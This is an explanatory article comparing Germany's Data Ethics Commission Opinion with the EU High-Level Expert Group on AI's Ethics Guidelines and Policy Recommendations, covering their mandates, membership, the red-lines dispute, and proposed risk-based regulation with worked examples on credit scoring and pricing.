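# Germany's Data Ethics Commission and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI compared

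## Who were the two groups, and what was each asked to do?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the Expert Group) was a panel of 52 specialists that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, from 2018 to 2020. The Data Ethics Commission (*Datenethikkommission*) was a 16-member panel that advised Germany's federal government over much of the same period. The Expert Group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019 and its Policy and Investment Recommendations in June. The Data Ethics Commission finished its work that October with a single report, the Opinion, with 75 recommendations. Unlike the similarly named European Commission, which is a permanent EU institution, it was a temporary panel with about a year to report.

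The expert group's Ethics Guidelines are voluntary, whereas the Data Ethics Commission called for an EU law in its Opinion. Some of this difference was already present in the two groups' mandates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March to 9 April 2018 | European Commission invites applications for the Expert Group |
| 5 June 2018 | German ministries issue their questions for the Data Ethics Commission |
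| 14 June 2018 | European Commission appoints the Expert Group's 52 members |
| 18 July 2018 | German government appoints the Data Ethics Commission, which starts work on 4 September |
| 18 December 2018 | Expert Group publishes a draft of the Ethics Guidelines; comments close on 1 February 2019 |
| 8 April 2019 | Expert Group publishes the Ethics Guidelines |
| 26 June 2019 | Expert Group publishes the Policy Recommendations; piloting of its assessment list begins |
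| 23 October 2019 | Data Ethics Commission presents its Opinion |
| 1 December 2019 | Piloting ends |
| February 2020 | European Commission publishes its White Paper on options for regulating AI |
| July 2020 | Expert Group presents the final assessment list |

### Binding rules, voluntary guidance and EU law

A binding rule is a legal duty that authorities or courts can enforce, so a company that breaks it may face a fine, a claim for damages or an order to stop. Voluntary guidance describes what people ought to do, but they can choose whether to follow it.

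EU law normally starts with a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text before it becomes law. Germany's federal government, the Bundesregierung (2018), told German members of parliament that the three institutions were still negotiating a copyright directive two years after the European Commission proposed it in September 2016. Parliament and Council both wanted to add a clause on commercial text and data mining. The Data Ethics Commission wanted a regulation for algorithmic systems. A regulation applies directly across the EU, while a directive sets aims that each member state writes into its own law.

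Neither panel had a formal place in this procedure. Smuha (2019), a lawyer who coordinated the Expert Group for the European Commission, pointed out in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that expert groups cannot create binding rules. The Data Ethics Commission was further removed, since it advised one member state's government, which can argue and vote in the Council but cannot propose an ordinary EU law by itself. The Data Ethics Commission wanted legislators to adopt binding rules, but its Opinion had no more legal force than the Ethics Guidelines.

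### The two mandates

Germany's Data Ethics Commission originated in the coalition agreement of early 2018, in which the CDU, CSU and SPD promised a commission that within one year would give government and parliament a framework for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, AI and digital innovation. In June the interior and justice ministries set out questions for it on algorithm-based forecasts and decisions, AI, and data. According to *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020) by Marit Hansen, a state data protection commissioner who sat on the panel, the members were to develop ethical benchmarks and guidelines, and to propose "recommendations or regulatory options" for putting those guidelines into practice and supervising them. The Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's English-language page *Data Ethics Commission* describes the request more bluntly, as one for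 recommendations for action and "suggestions for possible legislation".

The Data Ethics Commission reorganized this brief under two headings, data and algorithmic systems, because its members saw AI as just one kind of algorithmic system, raising much the same ethical and legal questions as the others. The government appointed the commission on 18 July 2018 and received its Opinion fifteen months later, slightly behind schedule. Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner and a member from January 2019, told an audience shortly after the handover that the questions would have been enough work for five to ten years (Kelber 2019, *Alle meine Daten*).

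According to the official register entry reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the European Commission asked the Expert Group to propose AI ethics guidelines and, separately, to recommend next steps. These recommendations would feed into policy development and the "legislative evaluation process". The group was also to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone interested. The ethics guidelines were for people who build, deploy or use AI systems at work, while the policy advice was for EU institutions and member states.

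The groups' different mandates explain nearly all of the difference in legal ambition where the Ethics Guidelines are concerned. The European Commission explicitly asked the Expert Group for a non-binding text, and Smuha called complaints to the group about this "misplaced or, at the very least, wrongly addressed". She was not a neutral observer, but she seems right on this point.

The wording of the mandates explains only part of the difference between the Data Ethics Commission's Opinion and the Expert Group's second text, the Policy Recommendations, which is its closest counterpart. The Expert Group was asked for policy advice, and nothing in that request stopped it from asking for laws. In the Policy Recommendations it did ask the European Commission to explore some, in rather cautious language. The Data Ethics Commission wrote flatly that regulation is necessary and "cannot be replaced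 by ethical principles". Its mandate to provide "recommendations or regulatory options" invited that answer but did not require it, because the group could have proposed only softer measures. The membership of the two groups may also explain some of the difference.

### Membership

The European Commission held an open call and chose from about 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. The German government appointed its 16 members directly. Most sat as individuals, but three seats belonged to institutions: the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and the federal data protection commissioner. Kelber therefore joined halfway through, when he succeeded Andrea Voßhoff as commissioner.

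The table sorts members by the posts given for them in two published lists, the German one from October 2019 and the European one from June 2018, which survives in a copy titled *europa.eu AI* (2018). It counts trade associations as industry, and research institutes and one think tank as academia. The last column gives the European Commission's own tally of the EU group's final make-up, from *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022).

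| Background | Data Ethics Commission (16) | Expert Group, June 2018 (52) | Expert Group, final (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 2 (13%) | 20 (38%) | 23 (46%) |
| Academia and research | 10 (63%) | 18 (35%) | 17 (34%) |
| Civil society | 1 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 6 (12%) |
| Public bodies | 3 (19%) | 4 (8%) | 4 (8%) |
| Unclear from the listed post | 0 | 5 (10%) | 0 |

The five unclear cases include Jaan Tallinn, whose entry reads "Founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa", and one or two consultants. However they are classified, business had at least three times the share of seats on the Expert Group that it had on the German panel. German business alone had six people on the Expert Group (from Bayer, BMW, Bosch, SAP, Zalando and the BDI), compared with two on the Data Ethics Commission. In answer to a parliamentary question, EU commissioner Breton defended the number of companies by saying that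 the group needed firms of different types and sizes from different sectors.

The two groups also differed in their share of lawyers. Five of the ten academics on the Data Ethics Commission were legal scholars, while the Expert Group's 52 members included, going by job titles, three legal academics and a solicitor. Hansen remarked that, despite the Commission's name, few of its members had a thorough training in ethics, and more had a background in law than in any other discipline. She thought this fitted the assignment. If she was right, the German government chose members who suited the questions it asked, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the mandate from the effect of the membership.

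There is little evidence that industry softened the Expert Group's advice. Smuha recalled that opinions on the most disputed points often did not divide along stakeholder lines, though her examples concern what belonged in the Ethics Guidelines, not whether Europe needed new laws. Germany's commission included Dieter Kempf, then president of the industry federation BDI, and still adopted its recommendations by consensus, including the one for an EU regulation. The proportion of lawyers in each group seems a likelier explanation for the difference in advice, but this is a guess based on job titles.

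Nobody from the German panel was among the Expert Group's 52 original members. This doesn't cover later members, whom the European Commission appointed from a reserve list to fill vacancies. Three institutions had someone on each body. The BDI had Kempf on the German panel and his colleague Iris Plöger on the Expert Group. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence had Wolfgang Wahlster on the German panel and Philipp Slusallek on the Expert Group. The University of Vienna had the lawyer Christiane Wendehorst, one of the Data Ethics Commission's two co-spokespersons, on the German panel and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh on the Expert Group.

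Two members of the German panel also worked for or advised the European Commission. Paul Nemitz was a principal adviser in its department for justice and consumers, while the department for communications networks and technology ran the Expert Group. Christiane Woopen, one of the German panel's two co-spokespersons, chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission. That group's statement on AI was the Expert Group's first theoretical input, presented at the opening meeting in June 2018 by a representative whom Smuha does not name. Ideas could have passed between the two panels in either direction through Nemitz and Woopen, but their posts alone are not evidence of this.

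In November 2018, the German government told parliament that the Expert Group had taken no part in drafting Germany's AI strategy, although the government was in constant contact with the European Commission and its expert groups. The Data Ethics Commission had already published recommendations on the strategy by then.

### Meetings and agreement

Both panels decided by consensus. The Expert Group's rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, and any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion. According to Smuha, nobody did so for the Ethics Guidelines. The members agreed on the document as a whole, but noted on its first page that they did not necessarily all agree with every statement in it. They argued until the last hour of the last meeting about whether to list artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can) among the risks.

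The Expert Group had little time for debate. The European Commission wanted a first draft within six months of the first meeting and a revised one three months later, and some of the loudest complaints about this schedule came from within the group. The 52 members met nine times, on 13 days in all, before adopting the Ethics Guidelines, and did the rest of their work online. The Data Ethics Commission met in private every month for at least two days, in one of the two ministries, and added a retreat of several days in July 2019. At that pace, its 16 members would meet on at least 18 days in nine months. Divided by the number of members, that is more than four times the Expert Group's meeting time.

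According to Hansen, the German members agreed very quickly on general, abstract statements and needed discussion only once they looked at the details. They then worked through concrete scenarios until they had common ground for recommendations. Kelber remembered pleas both for freedom of medical research and for protecting patients' data, and sessions that ran late into the evening towards the end. Neither panel had an easy schedule, but the smaller German panel had more opportunity to move beyond agreement on principles.

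### Consultation and piloting

The Expert Group consulted far more openly. After it presented its draft on 18 December 2018, anyone could comment through an online form, and more than 500 comments had arrived by the deadline of 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting in January.

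The Expert Group revised its draft in response to comments. Many respondents objected that the draft mixed up ethics and law, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The Expert Group set up a small legal task force to review the document. It separated lawful AI from ethical AI, which the draft had treated as one component, and the final text states more firmly that the guidelines do not replace any present or future regulation. Respondents also asked what to do when principles conflict, so the members added a section on trade-offs. Others found the slogan of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow and thought the framework should cover any AI used in Europe, wherever it was made. The public was as divided as the experts on artificial general intelligence. Some respondents objected to the guidelines being voluntary, but the Expert Group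 had no power to change that.

The Data Ethics Commission listened mainly to people it had invited. It held a public conference in February 2019 on self-determination in the age of AI, with invited talks, and a public round table in May with participants from Germany and abroad. It heard outside experts at some of its closed sessions and exchanged views with other German bodies, including the parliamentary inquiry on AI and the government's Digital Council. Hansen mentions no published draft or open call for written comments in her account of these methods. These steps may matter less for a report to a government than for guidelines that thousands of firms are supposed to adopt voluntarily, but companies and citizens whom the proposed law would affect had less opportunity to react before the recommendations were final.

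The Expert Group kept collecting feedback after it published the Ethics Guidelines. Their third chapter contains an assessment list, a set of questions developers can use to check their own systems. The members had hoped to test the list on a few real cases first but could not do so before the deadline, so they released it as a pilot version. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), organisations could try the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and report back through a survey or by uploading comments to the European AI Alliance, and some gave in-depth interviews. The Expert Group presented the revised version in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool for self-assessment.

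## What did the EU group ask for, and was all of it voluntary?

The Ethics Guidelines are entirely voluntary, but in the Policy Recommendations the Expert Group called for a ban on one use of AI and asked the EU to consider new legal duties for other uses.

### How the Ethics Guidelines work

The Ethics Guidelines center on "trustworthy AI", which must be lawful, ethical and robust. Robust means safe and reliable enough that a well-meant system does not cause harm by accident.

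The group largely left "lawful" aside. *AI in the EU* (Larsson, 2021) points out that the group described its guidelines as "not meant to provide legal advice" or guidance on complying with existing law. A company that reads them learns that it must obey the law, but not which laws apply to its product. This made sense for a group with a mandate to write about ethics, but it is awkward in practice. EU law already covers several of the group's ethical topics, such as privacy and discrimination, and a company can't tell from the guidelines alone where its legal duties end.

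The rest of the document moves from abstract to concrete. The first chapter sets out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. The December 2018 draft had a fifth principle, beneficence ("do good"), which Smuha lists among the points the members disputed most.

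The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. The group merged eight of the draft's ten requirements into four, kept the other two, and added one on society and the environment.

| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, informed choices by users, human control of the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reproducible results |
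| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, quality of the data, who may have access to it |
| Transparency | Traceable and explainable decisions, telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, involving those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on society and democracy |
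| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, handling of trade-offs, redress |

The assessment list in the third chapter then breaks each requirement down into questions.

Few of the group's values were new. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Smuha in the same law journal, Molavi Vasse'i (2019) counted more than 80 existing sets of AI ethics guidelines and thought the European Commission could simply have referred to human rights, which are already binding. But she granted that the group's guidelines were detailed enough for companies to build internal standards on. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta were otherwise critical but also found the text "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier voluntary codes.

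### From a principle to a question

When a bank uses an AI system to decide on loan applications, for example, the relevant principle is respect for human autonomy, and the corresponding requirement is human agency and oversight. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces the passage in which the group links the two, saying that AI systems should support people's own decision-making and "allow for human oversight".

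The European Commission's summary of the guidelines lists three approaches to oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can step in at every decision, so a loan officer might review each refusal before it goes out. With a human on the loop, people help design the system and then monitor it, so staff might watch the pattern of refusals and intervene when something looks wrong. With a human in command, someone oversees the system's whole activity and can decide whether and when to use it.

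The bank then finds questions in the assessment list, such as who the human in control is, when that person can intervene, and whether there is a stop button or other procedure for safely aborting an operation.

If the bank truthfully answers that nobody controls the system and nothing can stop it, that answer has no legal consequences. The Expert Group's list has no pass mark, the bank doesn't have to show its answers to any authority, and customers can't sue over a bad answer. The bank may still be breaking the law, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect people. In that case, the customer's claim comes from the GDPR and doesn't depend on the Expert Group's work.

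### The dispute over red lines

Some members wanted the guidelines to rule out certain uses of AI, whatever their benefits. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group gave this task to Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They held workshops and drew up a list of "red lines" that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

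When the European Commission published a draft for comment in December 2018, the section was already called "Critical concerns raised by AI", so the public never saw the earlier heading. The group admitted at the start of the section that its members had not agreed on how far these areas were a concern. The wording that followed varied in firmness. The group wrote firmly that a human "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. It supported the European Parliament's call for a binding common position on autonomous weapons, but also remarked that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. On scoring, it asked only for transparency and a chance to opt out, although it had written a few pages earlier, in a passage on citizens' rights, that governments should never systematically score their citizens.

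In the final text, the group moved the concerns from the first chapter to a closing section, after a list of AI's beneficial opportunities. Gry Hasselbalch, another member, acknowledged in DataEthics.eu's *A human centric approach to AI* that the descriptions were now very general. Molavi Vasse'i found it worrying that the group could not agree to ban even social scoring. The group also reduced a passage on long-term risks, including conscious AI and AI that improves itself without supervision, to a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

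Metzinger blamed industry, and he and Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that company representatives had pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DigitalEurope, who declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl were on the losing side, but nobody seems to have contradicted their account. Industry was not behind everything Metzinger objected to, however. The members who threatened to resign over the long-term risks were two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, and Bergmann, who helped to draw up the red lines, came from a company.

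Hasselbalch (2019), in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, thought the quarrel was partly about a label. She wrote that the areas of concern had stayed in the document under another title, and that she had never cared much what they were called as long as they were there. This seems too relaxed, because a company will weigh a "concern" against other things but read a "red line" as an instruction to stop.

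Metzinger also overstated his case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. The final text, as Smuha quotes it, describes some fundamental rights as absolute, giving human dignity as the example. It also says that if developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not proceed with the system in that form. The guidelines therefore set a general limit, but they don't list specific uses that exceed it, so each company decides for itself whether it has gone too far.

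### Was it ethics-washing?

In slides for a European Parliament seminar three weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics-washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He argued that binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate rules were needed. He repeated the charge in a newspaper article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes at length. There he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He objected to the term "trustworthy AI" on the grounds that only people can be trustworthy. Smuha answered that the final text applies the term to the people and organisations around a system as well as to the system itself.

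Apart from the mandate, her main defence was that critics were looking at one document in isolation. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and the European Commission was speeding up its reviews of some of them. The Commission had never announced a pause in new regulation. The same group was also working on a second report, on legislation. She added that the consensus rule kept any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others.

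The argument from consensus is weaker than it looks, because a rule that stops any faction from forcing a text through also lets a determined minority keep something out. Metzinger said this had happened to the red lines. Smuha's argument from the second report is stronger. The main difficulty for her position is that the ethics work did delay the legal work for a while. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. But by Metzinger's definition, ethics-washing requires an intention to delay, and the tight timetable explains this delay well enough. The delay was also short, since the group's advice on regulation came out in June 2019.

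Germany's Data Ethics Commission called for an EU regulation six months after Klöver and Fanta suggested that it might be another ethics exercise done for show.

### The Policy Recommendations of June 2019

The Policy Recommendations contain 33 proposals, or more than 100 counting sub-points, covering research funding, education, data infrastructure and public services as well as law. Klöver and Fanta reported that Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, the consumer advocate and the industry lobbyist from the red-lines dispute, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals. That may be why the parts on regulation are in tension with each other.

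The group recommended that new rules be based on risk, with stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. For especially risky AI, it wanted the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before anyone has proved harm. It also asked the EU to map its existing laws and evaluate how well they deal with AI before writing new ones. These points appear among the highlights in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation that members of the group founded.

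The group went further for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. According to Smuha, it asked the European Commission to consider three legal duties for these systems: traceability, which means keeping records from which others can reconstruct how a decision was made; auditability, which means that someone can check the system; and oversight before the system goes into use. Traceability and auditability come directly from the group's own voluntary Ethics Guidelines, so it was proposing to make parts of them binding.

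It also returned to the subjects of the red-lines dispute. The table compares the December 2018 draft with the Policy Recommendations, using summaries from ALLAI and from *Two new developments from the EU high level working group on AI*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

| Use of AI | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | Policy Recommendations, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people | Transparent procedure and, ideally, an opt-out | Ban scoring of individuals on a mass scale |
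| Identifying people automatically | Strong concern where neither law nor core values clearly justify it | Refrain from unjustified tracking, identification or profiling by biometric recognition |
| AI that passes for human | Developers should make sure people know or can find out | Require systems to disclose that they are not human |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for a binding common position | Monitor and restrict their development |

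The group was more guarded on surveillance. It told governments to refrain from "disproportionate" mass surveillance of individuals, which leaves room for argument about what is proportionate. It also asked for clear and strict rules where the purpose is national security, as Smart Cities Dive reported. After a year's work, the group had one clear ban to propose, but it also returned to the idea of "red lines". Hasselbalch cites recommendation 29.3, in which the group called for a dialogue with affected people and organisations to define these lines, which could lead to prohibitions.

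The EU group also warned against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" and preferred principles-based rules where technology changes fast. Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* included a complaint that this contradicts the group's call for new regulation later in its report. The two need not conflict, because authorities can enforce principles-based laws as well as prescriptive ones. A prescriptive law tells a company exactly what to do, such as which test to run, while a principles-based law sets a goal and leaves the method open.

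The Expert Group had therefore moved towards regulation almost four months before the Data Ethics Commission presented its Opinion. Both bodies wanted rules that grow stricter with risk. But the Expert Group mostly asked the European Commission to explore or consider legal duties, and it did not develop a risk scale like the Data Ethics Commission's five levels.

### Too weak or too strict?

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Michael Veale (2020), a technology law scholar at University College London, found significant deficits in the group's proposals. He criticised how the group framed the issues and the choice of people and expertise behind the report. He also argued that it neglected the power and infrastructure underlying today's information economy. A duty to keep records about each AI system, for example, does nothing about a firm's control over the phones, app stores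 and data on which everyone else's systems depend. The group did address market power to some extent by recommending that competition authorities take data advantages into account. But most of its regulatory proposals concern what an AI system does, so Veale's objection largely stands.

Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now, a member of the group, said that the report lacked "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms", according to Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*. Access Now welcomed the proposed ban on scoring, but objected in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as quickly as possible.

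The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the group had asked for too much. In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot objected in particular to the proposal that the European Commission consider a "mandatory obligation to conduct a trustworthy AI assessment" for some private-sector systems. She wanted such assessments to stay voluntary, with some protection from liability for companies that carry them out. She also faulted the group for treating the GDPR as a fixed standard without asking whether it holds back AI in Europe. She saw little evidence that AI from outside Europe is less trustworthy or that many customers would pay for ethical AI.

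Chivot's questions about the market are fair, since the group's case for trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage relied more on hope than data. Her objection to mandatory assessment also confirms that the proposal had substance. Not all of industry opposed the report. BSA (2019), which represents software companies, welcomed its risk-based approach.

### The pilot and the revised list

The assessment list was the only part of the Ethics Guidelines still open to change. FERMA, the European risk managers' federation, told its members that the pilot would revise the list but not the principles or requirements. By autumn 2019, more than 450 stakeholders had registered for the pilot, according to Molavi Vasse'i, and over 350 eventually took part.

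The result was the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI, published in July 2020. It keeps the seven requirements but adds questions about fundamental rights before them, covering discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression. The questions on human oversight are more specific. A company now states whether it has a human in the loop, on the loop or in command, and whether the people responsible have been trained in oversight. The web version also shows the company its strengths and weaknesses under each requirement and gives recommendations. The bank in the earlier example would get a clearer warning that nobody is supervising its loan decisions, but it could lawfully ignore the warning unless a law required supervision.

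## What did the German commission want to make law?

The Data Ethics Commission argued for binding rules partly on democratic grounds. Its members thought that an elected legislature should make the central decisions about technology that seriously affects fundamental rights, and that companies could not replace it by adopting their own principles.

But the commission did not want to turn all of ethics into law. It warned that overly rigid legislation could leave German companies unable to keep up with technology abroad. It also thought authorities made too little use of existing laws, particularly against the biggest companies. For algorithms, the Opinion proposed tying duties to the harm a system could do.

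### Why algorithmic systems and not just AI

The proposed law would cover both AI and much simpler software that sorts, scores or decides. *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, reproduces the panel's definition of AI. The panel uses "AI" as a collective term for technologies that process potentially very large and varied data sets in a complex way that more or less imitates human intelligence. These technologies produce a result that may then take effect automatically.

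A law that used only that definition would leave gaps. Suppose one lender rejects applicants using a model trained on millions of past loans, while another uses a fixed table that adds ten points for a permanent job and subtracts five for a recent move. The table hardly imitates human intelligence, but applicants rejected by either method are denied a loan.

Data protection law leaves a different gap, because the GDPR covers only personal data. The Data Ethics Commission pointed out that a system can harm people even if it uses no personal data. An industrial robot trained on sensor readings, for example, can injure someone.

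The panel also distinguished three degrees of machine involvement in a decision:

- In an **algorithm-based** decision, a person uses computed information but makes up their own mind. A loan officer might read a credit score alongside the rest of the file.
- In an **algorithm-driven** decision, a person still decides, but the output leaves them little real choice. The officer might need a manager's permission to depart from the score.
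- In an **algorithm-determined** decision, the consequences follow automatically. The software refuses the loan and nobody looks at the case.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, covers only the last of these. The Data Ethics Commission thought the other two could affect people almost as strongly and wanted safeguards for them as well. It also proposed replacing Article 22's prohibition with a more flexible regime based on risk.

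### How to judge criticality

Criticality is a system's potential for harm, which depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Data Ethics Commission judged severity by the rights at stake (such as life, privacy or freedom from discrimination), how badly an individual could suffer, how many people the system affects, and the total damage. Harm to society also counts, because it can exceed the sum of individual losses. For example, a system that slightly distorts the news each voter sees might do little harm to any one voter but still sway an election.

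The likelihood of harm depends on how large a part the software plays in the decision, how complex the decision is, what effects it has and whether they are reversible. Reversibility seems to affect severity at least as much. Both likelihood and severity can also depend on who runs the system. The commission distinguished the state from private companies, and thought a company's market power could matter too, presumably because its customers can't easily go elsewhere.

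The commission wanted each application graded as a whole, including its setting, its training data and the people who build and use it. The same text-sorting program might be harmless in a company's post room and critical in an office that handles asylum claims.

The panel left the scoring method to lawmakers and asked them to develop one set of criteria for all algorithmic systems. It called the five levels only a useful first stage. Clifford Chance welcomed many of the proposals but said the legislature still had to turn them into workable legal requirements.

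### The five levels

Each level up to the fourth adds measures to those below it.

| Level | Potential for harm | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures; the general quality rules for products still apply |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to authorities, checks after launch, access to information for people affected |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Approval before use, for example through licensing |
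| 4 | Serious | Publication of the factors, their weightings, the data and the decision model; constant supervision through a live interface |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the response of the German digital industry association, cites two of the Opinion's examples. The algorithm in a drinks machine is at Level 1, while online prices that move with supply and demand but are the same for every customer are at Level 2. The panel thought such pricing usually has a low potential for harm, but enough to matter because it might conceal discrimination. A delivery service that charges more where it has few competitors could end up charging poor districts more, even without any data on its customers' incomes.

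The Data Ethics Commission wanted the government to consider measures up to and including licensing, which it associated with Level 3, for online platforms that act as gatekeepers to news and opinion. At Level 4, a live interface would let officials watch a running system at any time instead of waiting for a report. This matters most for software that keeps learning, because a licensing test shows only how the system worked that day.

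The panel's list of ethically indefensible uses of data suggests what it might have wanted to ban. The list includes total surveillance and the deliberate exploitation of people's weaknesses. The panel would also have allowed algorithmic systems only peripheral tasks in courts and lawmaking, which comes close to a partial ban.

The commission also considered other government uses particularly sensitive and wanted at least a comprehensive risk assessment for them. But it saw enormous potential in automating administrative work, especially services and benefits, and asked lawmakers to permit more of it.

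The commission wanted the law to require labelling and risk assessments from Level 2 upwards. It was more tentative about the measures for higher levels than the table suggests, writing that licensing "may be justified" at Level 3 and that the live interface "may be required" at Level 4.

### The proposed EU regulation

In recommendation 43, the Data Ethics Commission proposed a Regulation on Algorithmic Systems (EU-ASR). It would be horizontal, meaning that the same basic rules would apply in every sector. These rules would cover which systems are allowed, how companies must design them, what companies must disclose, what rights affected people have and who supervises. More specific EU or national laws would add detail for fields such as medicine or finance.

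The authorities that already know each sector would do most of the supervision. A new national centre of competence would give them technical expertise, and operators of critical systems would have to name a contact person, much as many companies already appoint a data protection officer.

The labelling duty would require operators to make clear when and to what extent they use an algorithmic system. It would apply at any level if people might mistake a machine for a human in a way that matters ethically. The Expert Group had asked for much the same disclosure four months earlier.

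Besides data protection, the published risk assessment would cover risks to people's self-determination, bodily integrity and property, and the risk of discrimination. It would also report how the operator measures the quality and fairness of its data, and how often the system makes mistakes, including for particular groups where necessary. For example, a system that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 80% of the time for recent immigrants.

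People affected by fully automated decisions already have a right under the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic involved. The panel wanted to extend this right to all profiling, whether or not a decision follows, and in graded form to decisions that people make with the help of algorithms. In some cases the operator would also have to explain the individual result, for example by telling an applicant that two missed payments last spring caused the refusal, not just that payment history counts towards the score. Journalists and researchers could get access to some information even if a system had never affected them personally.

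German law has long let competitors and consumer associations bring certain cases themselves. The Data Ethics Commission thought such suits, under contract, fair trading and anti-discrimination law, could play a key role in enforcement alongside the authorities. A shopper overcharged by four euros may never notice and will not hire a lawyer, but an association can sue without the shopper's authorisation.

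On liability, the panel said that an operator that uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it as it would be for the helper. It rejected making highly autonomous systems "electronic persons", which would have legal personality and owe damages themselves. It found this ethically indefensible if it was based on treating humans and machines as equivalent, and useless if it only created a new type of company. The panel also expected changes to the EU's Product Liability Directive, which dates from the 1980s.

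### The softer tools

The Data Ethics Commission supported several measures short of detailed legislation, including technical standards from accredited bodies and quality seals that would show consumers that a system is reliable. The seals could be voluntary or compulsory.

The German commission also thought an Algorithmic Accountability Code was worth considering, inspired by the "comply or explain" model, in which a company follows a code or explains why it has not. A commission independent of the state could write the code, with civil society involved. The code would be softer than a statute in that the state would not write it, but it would hardly be voluntary, because the law would oblige operators to declare their willingness to comply, and the code would bind them.

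### Personalised prices under both reports

An online shop might set a different price for each customer based on their location, device and past purchases. Uniform prices that follow supply and demand are already at Level 2, so personalised prices should be at least Level 2, and their greater risk of discrimination is an argument for Level 3.

Under the Opinion, the shop would have to tell customers that it uses an algorithmic system and publish a risk assessment. Customers could ask how the profiling works. At Level 3, the shop might need approval before using the system. The commission wanted better protection for groups that discrimination law does not currently cover, so the shop might be breaking the law if it consistently charged people in one neighbourhood more.

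The Data Ethics Commission was more specific about insurance. Its German summary gives the example of telematics tariffs, in which an insurer bases the premium on recorded behaviour such as driving style. The data must not intrude on intimate areas of life, and there must be a clear causal link between the data and the risk. Hard braking would probably meet these conditions, but the driver's taste in music would not, even if it happened to predict accidents.

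The panel also wanted a limit on the gap between personalised and ordinary prices, but did not specify a percentage. If lawmakers chose 20% and the ordinary premium were €500, the insurer could charge between €400 and €600.

The Ethics Guidelines raise many of the same concerns without imposing the duties. Working through the seven requirements, the shop would consider whether customers know AI is involved and can make an informed choice, whether its use of their data respects their privacy, and whether the prices are unfairly biased. But the shop itself would judge whether its trade-off between profit and fairness was acceptable.

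### Credit scoring under both reports

The Data Ethics Commission wanted a much more detailed legal framework for scoring. Credit scoring ranks high by its criteria because a wrong score can deprive someone of a home, the systems affect millions of people, and a refusal may be hard to undo. A small lender's scoring system might be at Level 3. There would be a strong case for placing a credit agency whose scores most banks rely on at Level 4, because of its market power.

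The table compares what each report would mean for a bank that scores loan applicants with AI.

| Issue | What the Opinion would require | What the Ethics Guidelines ask the bank to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell applicants when and how far an algorithmic system is involved | Whether applicants know they are dealing with AI |
| Explanation | Explain the logic and, in some cases, the individual refusal | Whether it can trace and explain its decisions |
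| Bias | Publish a risk assessment that covers fairness and error rates | Whether the system is unfairly biased |
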